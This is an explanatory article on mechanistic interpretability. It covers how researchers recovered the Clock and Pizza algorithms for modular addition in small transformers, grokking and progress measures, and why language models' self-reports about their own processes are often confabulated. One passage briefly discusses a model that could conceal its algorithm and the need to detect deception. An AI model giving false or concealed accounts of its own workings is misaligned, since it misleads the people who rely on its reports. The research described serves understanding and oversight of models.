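# Reverse-engineering algorithms that a model cannot report

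## What it means for a model to have a skill it cannot describe

People do many things reliably without being able to say how, and speaking a language is the usual example. An English speaker who hears "a red big car" notices that it sounds wrong and that "a big red car" would be fine, but few could state a rule that puts size before colour. Linguists have not settled what determines the order either. According to *Universal linguistic hierarchies are not innately wired. Evidence from multiple adjectives*, a leading theory holds that an inborn hierarchy fixes the order of adjectives, while a growing number of studies object that this explains very little.

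Neural networks raise the same puzzle. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, and nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows. Some networks learn to add this way. They correctly add pairs of numbers that never appeared in their training, so they have learned more than a list of answers, but they cannot describe what they learned. In a few cases, researchers have worked out the procedure and written it down as a formula or a short list of steps. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which examines a network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) to find out how it produces its outputs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared it to turning a compiled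 program back into readable source code. The questions are then how anyone can recover a procedure that the network cannot state, and whether the network could learn to state it.

### Three words for knowing

Know-how is knowledge that shows in doing something well, such as swimming or adding. Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, and it can be stated in a sentence or formula. Stich (1971), in *What Every Speaker Knows*, illustrated both with arithmetic, since a person may know how to do arithmetic and may know that 7 + 5 = 12. Philosophers still dispute whether know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge (*Knowledge How*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

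Stich also noted that someone with propositional knowledge of a fact has usually thought of it at some point, can understand a sentence that expresses it, and will assert it when asked, if inclined to be truthful. Ordinary speakers fail these tests for the rules of grammar, and most would not understand a rule if a linguist wrote it out. Stich concluded that speakers do not know the grammar of their language at all. A grammar is a theory that describes speakers, and it can describe them even if they have never heard of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist who rounds a corner without needing the complicated equations that describe how she keeps her balance.

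That leaves out the process in the speaker's head, which produces the right judgments and may well have parts that correspond to parts of the rule. This middle case is called tacit knowledge. The system holds no statement of the rule, but its internal structure drives its behaviour as the rule would. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, using conditions adapted from the philosopher Martin Davies, and distinguishes it from merely conforming to a rule.

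Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, but they may fit equally well the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. The network then conforms to both rules, but this doesn't show how it works. Saying that it has tacit knowledge of the ear rule means claiming that some part of the network responds to ears and that this part produces the answer. This stronger claim can be false even if every answer is correct.

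### Function and algorithm

Arithmetic has the same gap between what a system gets right and how it does so. A system's function is which output goes with which input, and its algorithm is the sequence of steps that gets from one to the other. The neuroscientist David Marr illustrated the distinction with a cash register, an example summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. The register's function is addition. Its algorithm adds the lowest digits first and carries when a sum exceeds nine, and its wires and transistors do the physical work. Many algorithms can compute the same function, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science stresses, so a full description of the function does not determine the algorithm.

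The school method for adding 36 and 59 starts on the right. Six and nine make 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. Then 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9, so the answer is 95.

A different method runs two calculations side by side. One estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92. The other tracks only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5, without carrying a digit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found roughly this method inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

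Both methods give 95, so the answer alone doesn't show which one was used. Mistakes may not show it either. Someone who forgets the carry in the school method gets 85, and so does someone using the other method whose rough estimate slips to 89, because 85 is the nearest number ending in 5. A table of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would also pass any test that stayed within that range. Identifying the algorithm therefore requires other evidence, which researchers with access to a neural network can get by recording and altering the numbers inside it.

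The distinction between function and algorithm also determines what would count as a good self-report, meaning a model's answer to a question about its own states, abilities or processes. The answer "I added the two numbers" correctly states the model's function but does not describe its algorithm.

### Why a report can fail

The simplest reason a model may be unable to describe a skill is that it has no language. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network's input is two numbers and an equals sign, and its output is a score for each number from 0 to 112. Nobody can ask this network how it adds, and its outputs could not express an answer. Yet it reaches nearly 100 per cent accuracy on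 the 70 per cent of possible pairs that the researchers kept out of its training.

Other networks can use language, but their descriptions of the process do not draw on the process itself. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate route. If so, nothing in training required the two to agree. The usual word for such a reply is confabulation, which means a plausible account of one's own process that is neither drawn from that process nor meant to deceive.

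The grammar example carries over to language models almost unchanged, and here there is a controlled test. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 open-source models pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct way compared the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

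preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Measuring the probability a model assigns to a sentence is the closest thing to observing what a speaker says, because that probability is by definition how likely the model is to produce the sentence. The other method is to ask the model directly, for example which of two sentences is better English. *Dancing with Deer (2025)*, a paper on constructions in language, makes the same distinction when it warns that asking a model to label grammatical constructions tests its explicit knowledge but not its tacit knowledge.

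Both methods picked the grammatical sentence more often than chance, and most models did well on both. But the two methods agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Song and colleagues then looked for privileged access, a model's ability to learn something about itself that an outside observer with comparable evidence could not. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should predict those probabilities better than they predict another model's, even a very similar one's. But a model's answers predicted the probabilities of very similar models, such as the same model trained from a different random start, about as well as they predicted its own.

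These models know how to use grammar and can answer questions about it, but the second ability does not seem to draw on the first in any special way. This result applies to models with no extra training in describing themselves, and it assumes that sentence probability is the true measure of what a model knows. The result could differ for models with such training or under another measure.

A model might also be able to report its algorithm but conceal it. Stich's condition about truthfulness helps separate this case from inability to report. A model that conceals has an accurate account available but is not inclined to give it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, as far as anyone can tell, had no accurate account to withhold, and a more honest version of it would presumably still have said that it carried the 1. The study of algorithms that a model cannot report covers networks that produce no language and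 networks whose explanations come from something other than the algorithm itself. Concealment is a different problem with different remedies, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists the detection of hidden intents such as deception as a separate need. But a false account reads the same whether the model is confabulating or lying, which is one more reason to want evidence from the activations.

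### The parts of a transformer

Almost all the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives its input as tokens, which in a language model are words, pieces of words or single characters. In the modular addition network, each number is one token and the equals sign is another.

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The small addition network uses 128 numbers per token, and large language models can use tens of thousands. This vector is the start of the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Two kinds of layer take turns. Attention layers move information between token positions. Each consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes how much to take from every position it can see and what to copy across. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on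 one position at a time: they multiply the vector out into a larger set of neurons, apply a simple non-linear operation such as setting negative values to zero, and multiply the result back down. If h is the stream as it enters a pair of layers, then, leaving out some rescaling,

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the final vector is the starting vector plus every layer's contribution. Researchers can therefore examine what each layer added. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it.

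A last multiplication turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token the network could output. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. In the addition network, attention brings information about the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, where a single MLP layer processes it. The network then produces 113 logits, and its answer is the number with the highest one.

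A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers trying to work out a method from these numbers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a describable property of the input or output. For example, one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when the two numbers to be added end in 6 and 9. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one computation. When researchers say they have found an algorithm in a network, they usually mean that they have found a circuit and can say what each part contributes.

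A feature that is active at the right moment is only correlated with the calculation. For example, a feature that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 may be a step in the calculation, or it may be a by-product that no later layer uses. Observing more sums will not distinguish these possibilities, because the feature would be active in both cases. Researchers can distinguish them with an intervention, in which they change the activations or weights and observe the effect on the output. An intervention that removes a component is called an ablation.

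Lindsey and colleagues give a clear example from outside arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and features for Texas are active as it does so. The model could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised that Austin tends to follow sentences like this one. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had been only a by-product, replacing them would not have had this effect. Sacramento is also the one answer expected from the two-step route, whereas merely damaging the model might have produced any wrong answer.

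Even so, the swap does not show that the two-step route is the only one. Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside it. Barez and colleagues list this among the method's general limits, because an intervention can confirm that one mechanism contributes to a behaviour while missing others that also contribute.

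## How the modular addition algorithm was recovered

Addition modulo P works like adding hours on a clock with P hours. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. The numbers from 0 to P − 1 can therefore be placed around a circle, where adding a number means moving that many steps clockwise, and P steps lead back to the start.

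Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that adds two numbers modulo 113 using one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. The network cannot explain how it adds, but it is very easy to study because it has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. A researcher can run all of them and record any neuron's activations in a grid, with a row for each first number and a column for each second number.

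The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the pairs, using weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each update so that only weights that keep reducing the error stay large. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others, which means it had memorised the training pairs. Accuracy on the unseen pairs changed little for thousands of epochs (passes through the training pairs), then climbed to nearly 100 per cent around epoch 10,000. Researchers at OpenAI had already reported this kind of delayed generalisation in small networks and called it grokking.

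### The algorithm

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. The angle for the number a is w × a, where

w = 2πk / P

and k is a whole number, the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers from 0 to P − 1 go round the circle once, in order. With k = 2 each step is twice as long and they go round twice. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. The algorithm then has four steps.

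1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) in the embedding, the table that turns each input token into a vector.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. Score every candidate answer c by how close its angle is to that sum:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

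4. Do this for several frequencies and add up the scores. The candidate with the highest total is the answer.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct c always gets the top score. The algorithm needs no step that takes a remainder, because adding P to a sum adds 2πk to its angle, which is k full turns and returns the point to where it was.

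Nanda and Lieberum (2022) pointed out in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the first account of this work, that the network needs almost no computation to produce sines and cosines. The embedding has a separate row for each number, so training can store any values there. Step 3 is also easy, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each candidate and can be stored in the output weights. Step 2 is difficult because it multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b, and most of a network's operations only multiply by fixed weights and add.

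### The algorithm by hand

Take P = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the answer is 2. With k = 1, one step round the circle is 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4. The number 5 then sits at 257.1 degrees and the number 4 at 205.7 degrees, and the embedding would hold

cos(5w) = −0.22, sin(5w) = −0.97

cos(4w) = −0.90, sin(4w) = −0.43

Step 2 gives

cos(9w) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin(9w) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

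These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, which represents the number 2. In step 3, the candidate c = 3, at 154.3 degrees, scores (−0.22)(−0.90) + (0.97)(0.43) = 0.62, while the right answer, c = 2, scores 1. Repeating the calculation for every candidate, and then again with k = 2, gives the following scores.

| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
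| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer beats the best wrong answer by only 0.38. With two, the lead grows to 1.60, because the right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while wrong answers that score well at one frequency score poorly at the other. The wrong answers 1 and 3 are close to the right answer, 2, on the first circle, and 5 and 6 are close to it on the second. Adding k = 3 brings the right answer's total to 3 and every wrong answer's total to exactly −0.5. The higher frequencies, k = 4, 5 and 6, only repeat the scores from the first three.

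With 113 numbers, the points on the circle are much closer together, and a single frequency would give the correct answer almost no lead over some wrong ones. Nanda and colleagues calculate that at k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps at that frequency make almost one full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Answers wrong by 16 score high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), and a third frequency, k = 52, is needed to lower their score.

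### From a clue to a hypothesis

Nobody started with this algorithm in mind. Tom Lieberum, working on an early version of the project, noticed that the network's activations were strongly periodic. If you colour the 113 × 113 grid by one neuron's activation, the pattern repeats at regular intervals in both directions. The attention heads show the same periodicity.

The natural tool for analyzing a repeating pattern is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a constant plus a cosine and a sine at each of 56 frequencies, so the evidence for wave structure is that only a few frequencies are needed. A table without any wave structure would need all 56 in roughly equal amounts. The network's embedding needed six, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of them, called the key frequencies (14,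 35, 41, 42 and 52).

This is strong evidence that the network works with waves. It suggests, but doesn't show, that the network uses the trigonometric identities, because periodic inputs could feed many different calculations. Nanda and colleagues therefore checked what the hypothesis implies later in the computation.

They started at the output, where a single matrix, which they call the neuron-logit map, converts the activity of the 512 neurons into the 113 logits. If the network scores candidates as in step 3, this matrix should contain only the waves cos(wc) and sin(wc) at the key frequencies, or ten directions for five frequencies. The matrix could have had a rank (the number of independent directions in it) as high as 113, but its rank was approximately 10, and those ten waves reproduced it with an error of under 0.55 per cent of its size.

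The hypothesis is also specific about what the neurons should supply along those ten directions, namely the cosines and sines of the summed angle. For the cosine at frequency 14, the researchers measured

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

The identity requires two products with equal coefficients and a minus sign between them, and the measurement comes very close to that. Such a close match would be very unlikely if the network combined its waves in some other way. Across the ten directions, the predicted cosine or sine accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variance across input pairs.

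For the logits themselves, Nanda and colleagues fitted the formula

logit(c) ≈ Σ α × cos(w(a+b−c))

with one coefficient α for each key frequency. There are 113 logits for each of 12,769 inputs, or about 1.4 million numbers in all, and a formula with five adjustable coefficients explained 95 per cent of their variance.

That leaves the multiplication in step 2. Part of it happens in the attention layer. A head multiplies what it copies from a token by how much attention it pays to that token, and in two of the four heads both quantities are waves of the same frequency, so the output contains products of waves. The other two heads merely strengthen the waves already there. The rest happens in the MLP layer, where Nanda and Lieberum had not expected to find it. Its neurons set negative values to zero, and that crude operation can approximate a product. If the input to a neuron is 0.5 + cos(wa)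 + cos(wb), the output is approximately

0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa)cos(wb)

The last term is one of the products in the identity. Most neurons also specialise in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, waves of that frequency and their products explain more than 85 per cent of the variance.

Nanda and Lieberum did not know why the embedding contains a sixth frequency, 31, that the neurons do not use, or how a group of neurons that are active on every input helps the network. In a later review of the work, Nanda wrote that the researchers never fully understood some parts of even this small model.

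### Removing parts of the network

The evidence so far is a set of formulas that fit the network's numbers well. A formula can fit well without describing what produces the answer, so the researchers tested their account with ablations.

The researchers measured the results by loss, the penalty that training reduces. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, so it is zero when the network is certain of the right answer. Spreading the probability evenly over all 113 numbers would give a loss of 4.73. The trained network's loss on pairs it had not seen in training was 0.00000024.

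Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, and removing any other frequency did no harm. The researchers then removed everything except the key frequencies. This left only 40 of the 12,769 wave components on the two-dimensional grid of inputs, or 0.3 per cent, and the loss was 70 per cent lower than the intact network's.

The size of that improvement matters little, because the loss was already tiny and accuracy was near its ceiling. The result rules out a second mechanism among the deleted components that the network also needed, and suggests that those components were mostly noise.

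The researchers also ran two ablations on the ten output directions. Keeping only the part of the MLP's activity that lies along them halved the loss. When the researchers removed that part and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing, so the activity outside those directions is of no use for adding. Replacing the activity of the 433 specialised neurons with the formulas fitted to them raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

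Together these tests are stronger evidence than the swap of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did not rule out other routes. Here the researchers also removed everything outside the proposed route, and the network's performance did not drop. This test was possible because the network is tiny and has a single task.

The findings also held in other networks. Four more training runs, differing only in their random starting weights, produced networks with three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies varied between runs, and one network used 40, 44 and 53. Nanda and colleagues also found variants of the same algorithm in networks with other prime moduli, more training data or two layers, although networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) had much less sparse embeddings. Researchers later disputed whether all such networks share one algorithm.

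It was unclear at first why one network settles on frequencies 14 and 35 and another on 40 and 44. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, offer an explanation for a simpler type of network without attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, and one comes to dominate during training. It is the frequency that happens to start out strongest and with its input and output waves best aligned, because it grows exponentially faster than the rest. They prove this for an idealised version of training. In the networks they trained, the 512 neurons together covered every available frequency, as in the P = 7 example once k = 3 is included and all the wrong answers tie.

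### The circuit forms before the behaviour changes

Once Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished circuit looked like, they could search for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They devised two progress measures to track its growth. Barez and colleagues define a progress measure as a single quantity, computed from a model's internals, that changes continuously as a mechanism forms and can therefore be used to detect the mechanism before the model's behaviour changes.

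Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the key frequencies from the logits. It falls once the wave circuit can do the task on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after the researchers delete only the key frequencies. This deletion should badly damage a network that relies on the wave circuit but barely affect one that relies on memory, because memorised answers should depend a little on all the frequencies.

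The two measures divide training into three phases.

| Epochs | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | low | high | falls | the network memorises the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | low | starts to fall | rises | the wave circuit forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | rises sharply | keeps falling | levels off | the memorised answers disappear |

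Throughout the middle phase, which lasts about 8,000 epochs, the network answers every training pair correctly but still fails on unseen pairs. Excluded loss rises during this phase, so the network must be gradually relying less on memory and more on the circuit to produce the same correct answers.

Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps late because, until then, the memorised solution adds noise to the logits for those pairs. When the researchers removed everything but the key frequencies from these intermediate networks, accuracy on unseen pairs improved. Once the circuit works, weight decay eventually removes the memorised solution, because the circuit solves the whole task with smaller weights than memorising requires. In networks trained without weight decay or other regularisation, grokking did not occur and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that no wave circuit formed.

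A behavioural test during the middle phase would correctly find that the network does not know how to add new pairs, but much of the structure for adding them was already in the weights. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, tried to extract this structure from simple networks without attention, trained on addition modulo 97. Swaroop copied the networks just after they had memorised their training pairs, when they scored 0 per cent on unseen pairs. For each neuron, Swaroop read off the dominant frequency and the positions of its waves, then rebuilt the network using perfectly regular waves with those frequencies and positions. The rebuilt networks got about 85 per cent of the unseen pairs right.

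Swaroop did the same with networks trained on data in which 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Those networks never learned to generalise and finished with 0.4 per cent accuracy, but the rebuilt versions reached 95.8 per cent.

Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. That may slightly overstate what the early networks had learned, because the rebuilding supplies part of the algorithm by giving every wave a clean shape and equal strength. When Swaroop kept the strengths that the early networks had learned, accuracy was lower, between 37 and 63 per cent. But the rebuilding can't have supplied everything, since it yields only chance accuracy when the starting weights are random, and the frequencies and positions of the waves came from the network.

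*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different experiment. It followed small networks learning addition modulo 31 while they got every training pair right and their training loss hardly changed. Refitting just the final readout on the training pairs alone produced 90 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the networks reached it themselves. The hidden features were therefore good enough for that accuracy well before the output made full use of them.

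Progress measures call for some caution, however, because a quantity that changes before grokking may have nothing to do with the circuit. Sivasankar (2026) reports this in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, after withdrawing an earlier claim to have discovered a precursor. In all 179 of Sivasankar's runs that grokked, the network finished memorising its training pairs before grokking, and on average it did so even before the proposed precursor appeared. Judged by timing alone, memorisation would be the better sign of a generalising circuit. The measures that Nanda and colleagues used have better support, because they track components that ablation had already shown to be necessary. But computing them requires knowing the key frequencies, which the researchers found by analysing the finished network, and the measures don't predict when grokking will happen.

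### From addition to multiplication

The same kind of transformer can also learn to multiply modulo 113. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that multiplication looked like a different and messier skill for some time because researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order when they applied the Fourier transform. With that ordering, they found every frequency present instead of a sparse set of key frequencies.

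Ordinary logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and modular arithmetic with a prime modulus has an equivalent. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except zero:

3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5

The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying 5 by 4 means adding their discrete logarithms, which are also 5 and 4, to get 9. Exponents repeat every six steps, so 9 counts as 3, and 3³ leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 5 × 4 = 20, which also leaves a remainder of 6. A network that can add on a circle can therefore multiply if it places the numbers around the circle in the order of their discrete logarithms.

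Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication, using the design and settings Nanda and colleagues had used for addition, and then sorted the rows of its embedding by discrete logarithm. This changed the embedding's spectrum from dense to sparse, with four key frequencies. In the new order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85 per cent of their activity at a single frequency, while in the usual order of the integers none had most of its activity at one.

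Nguyen reports no ablations, the final stage of the work on addition, but the evidence otherwise matches that work. The mechanism also appeared in only about 80 per cent of Nguyen's random starts. Sivasankar's experiments, however, support the claim that the ordering matters. In all 60 multiplication networks, which covered three prime moduli, a measure of shared structure among the neurons crossed a fixed threshold earlier with the numbers in discrete-logarithm order than in ordinary or random order. A fixed threshold somewhat favours the discrete-logarithm order, because even untrained networks score higher in it, but a fairer comparison gave the same result in at least 16 of the 20 networks for each prime.

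Recovering an algorithm depends partly on what the researcher thinks to look for. The multiplication networks contained the wave structure, but a reasonable analysis missed it. When an analysis finds no structure, the network may have no tidy algorithm, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong coordinates.

Discrete logarithms don't work for every modulus. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12, so you can't recover the original number by dividing by 3. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a modulus of 165 in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*. They propose that the network sorts numbers into classes by the factors they share with 165, and that division works within each class, so the network can use waves there as usual. The embeddings are consistent with this proposal, since a few frequencies account for over 94 per cent of the wave energy in each of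 the larger classes.

### Addition in pictures

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, moved further from the original setting by studying a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. They let the handwritten letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22, showed the model two letters, and trained it to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23.

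The model grokked. When each number had just one fixed picture, its activations concentrated on four frequencies, 1, 3, 7 and 9. The attention layer held separate waves for the two inputs, and at the entrance to the next layer products of waves had replaced them. The researchers had no logits to work back from, so they estimated the relevant directions from the activations that appear when the correct picture is already in place. Along the direction for the cosine at frequency 1 they measured

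138,910 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 139,849 sin(wa)sin(wb)

which is the identity from step 2 again, with coefficients that differ by less than one per cent.

Kim and colleagues then gave each letter 256 different handwritten versions, so that the model had to recognise the inputs before it could add them. The model needed an additional layer for this and reached 94 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs. It drew its answer over 50 steps, so the researchers could test when the addition took place. They interrupted the process at various steps and replaced the half-finished drawing with an equally noisy picture of a wrong letter. When they did this in the early steps, the model could still turn the wrong letter into the right one. Its success declined as the wave pattern in its activations faded, and from step 20 onwards it corrected none of the wrong letters and only removed the noise from them.

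## Rival descriptions of the same modular addition networks

Researchers have no original to check a recovered algorithm against. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition passed demanding tests, but another description might fit the same networks as well or better, and researchers have since proposed several.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and concluded that some of them use a different algorithm from the one Nanda and colleagues described. They named the earlier algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

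### Clock and Pizza

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, with w = 2πk/P as before, and both end by scoring every candidate answer c. They differ in how they combine the two inputs. The Clock multiplies coordinates to find the point at the summed angle, which lies on the circle. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two input points, which usually lies inside it:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

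The part in brackets is a direction at half the summed angle. The size of the factor in front gives the midpoint's distance from the centre, and a negative factor puts the midpoint on the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each answer has its own line. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices, hence the name.

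To get from the line to the answer, the network doubles the midpoint's angle. Opposite directions on a line are 180 degrees apart, so doubling makes them the same. This step doesn't require multiplying the inputs, because for any angle t

cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|

with an error of at most 0.17. Two neurons that set negative values to zero can produce an absolute value, one by handling x and the other by handling −x. The final scores are then

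Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

In the earlier example with P = 7 and k = 1, four pairs of numbers have the sum 2, which is at 102.9 degrees on the circle.

| Inputs | Direction of midpoint | Right answer's score, Pizza | Right answer's score, Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51.4° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 5 | 231.4° | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 1.00 |
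| 3 and 6 | 231.4° | 0.22 | 1.00 |

Doubling either direction gives 102.9 degrees, so the Pizza gets all four sums right. But 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, and the right answer scores only 0.08 higher than the best wrong one, compared with 0.38 for the Clock. If two numbers are exactly opposite, as can happen with an even modulus, their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum, so the Pizza fails. Other frequencies can make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

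### Telling the two apart

Accuracy cannot separate the two algorithms, so Zhong and colleagues devised two other measurements.

Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation among all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza, whose logit depends on that difference, and high for the Clock. Gradient symmetricity compares the effect on a logit of slightly changing the first number's embedding with the effect of slightly changing the second's. These effects are identical if the network averages the two embeddings, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other.

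Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed so that every head weighted all positions equally.

| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |

They then cut the embeddings down to a single circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed when the inputs differed by particular amounts, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the remaining logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

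Zhong and colleagues argue that attention supplies the multiplication the Clock needs, so holding attention constant removes that multiplication. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock above a certain strength. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. They suggest that extra width makes the MLP more capable but does little for attention, since each attention weight is still a single number.

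Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these to analyse later.

### A closer look at one step

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and established that it doubles the angle, but this does not show how it does so. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined the individual neurons of a network with fixed attention. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has an input phase φ, which determines where its wave peaks. The phase of its output wave is almost exactly 2φ, and the neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

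Adding up such neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. With infinitely many neurons the sum would become an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result is the cosine that the network needs to score c. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so its rectangles only approximate the true area, with an average error of 3 to 5 per cent in the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely.

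Numerical integration is therefore a more detailed description of the Pizza algorithm's doubling step rather than a rival to it. It fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had the same main frequency at the input and output of every neuron. Among those 100, the phases approximately doubled at all key frequencies in 78 networks and were roughly evenly spaced in 54.

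One of their results looked awkward for the Pizza. The Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in this network's logits and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent. Yip and colleagues traced this to weaker waves in the neurons at twice their main frequency, which add a term proportional to

−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c))

This term favours the right answer most strongly when the two inputs are opposite, which is where the Pizza is weakest. For 3 and 6 in the example above, its first factor is 0.90. Adding the term compensates for the Pizza's weakness, so the logits resemble the Clock's. Zhong and colleagues had derived the same term but considered it unimportant for the final predictions, because the circles responsible for it reached only 16.7 per cent accuracy by themselves. Even if they were right, the term could still change the size of the logits considerably.

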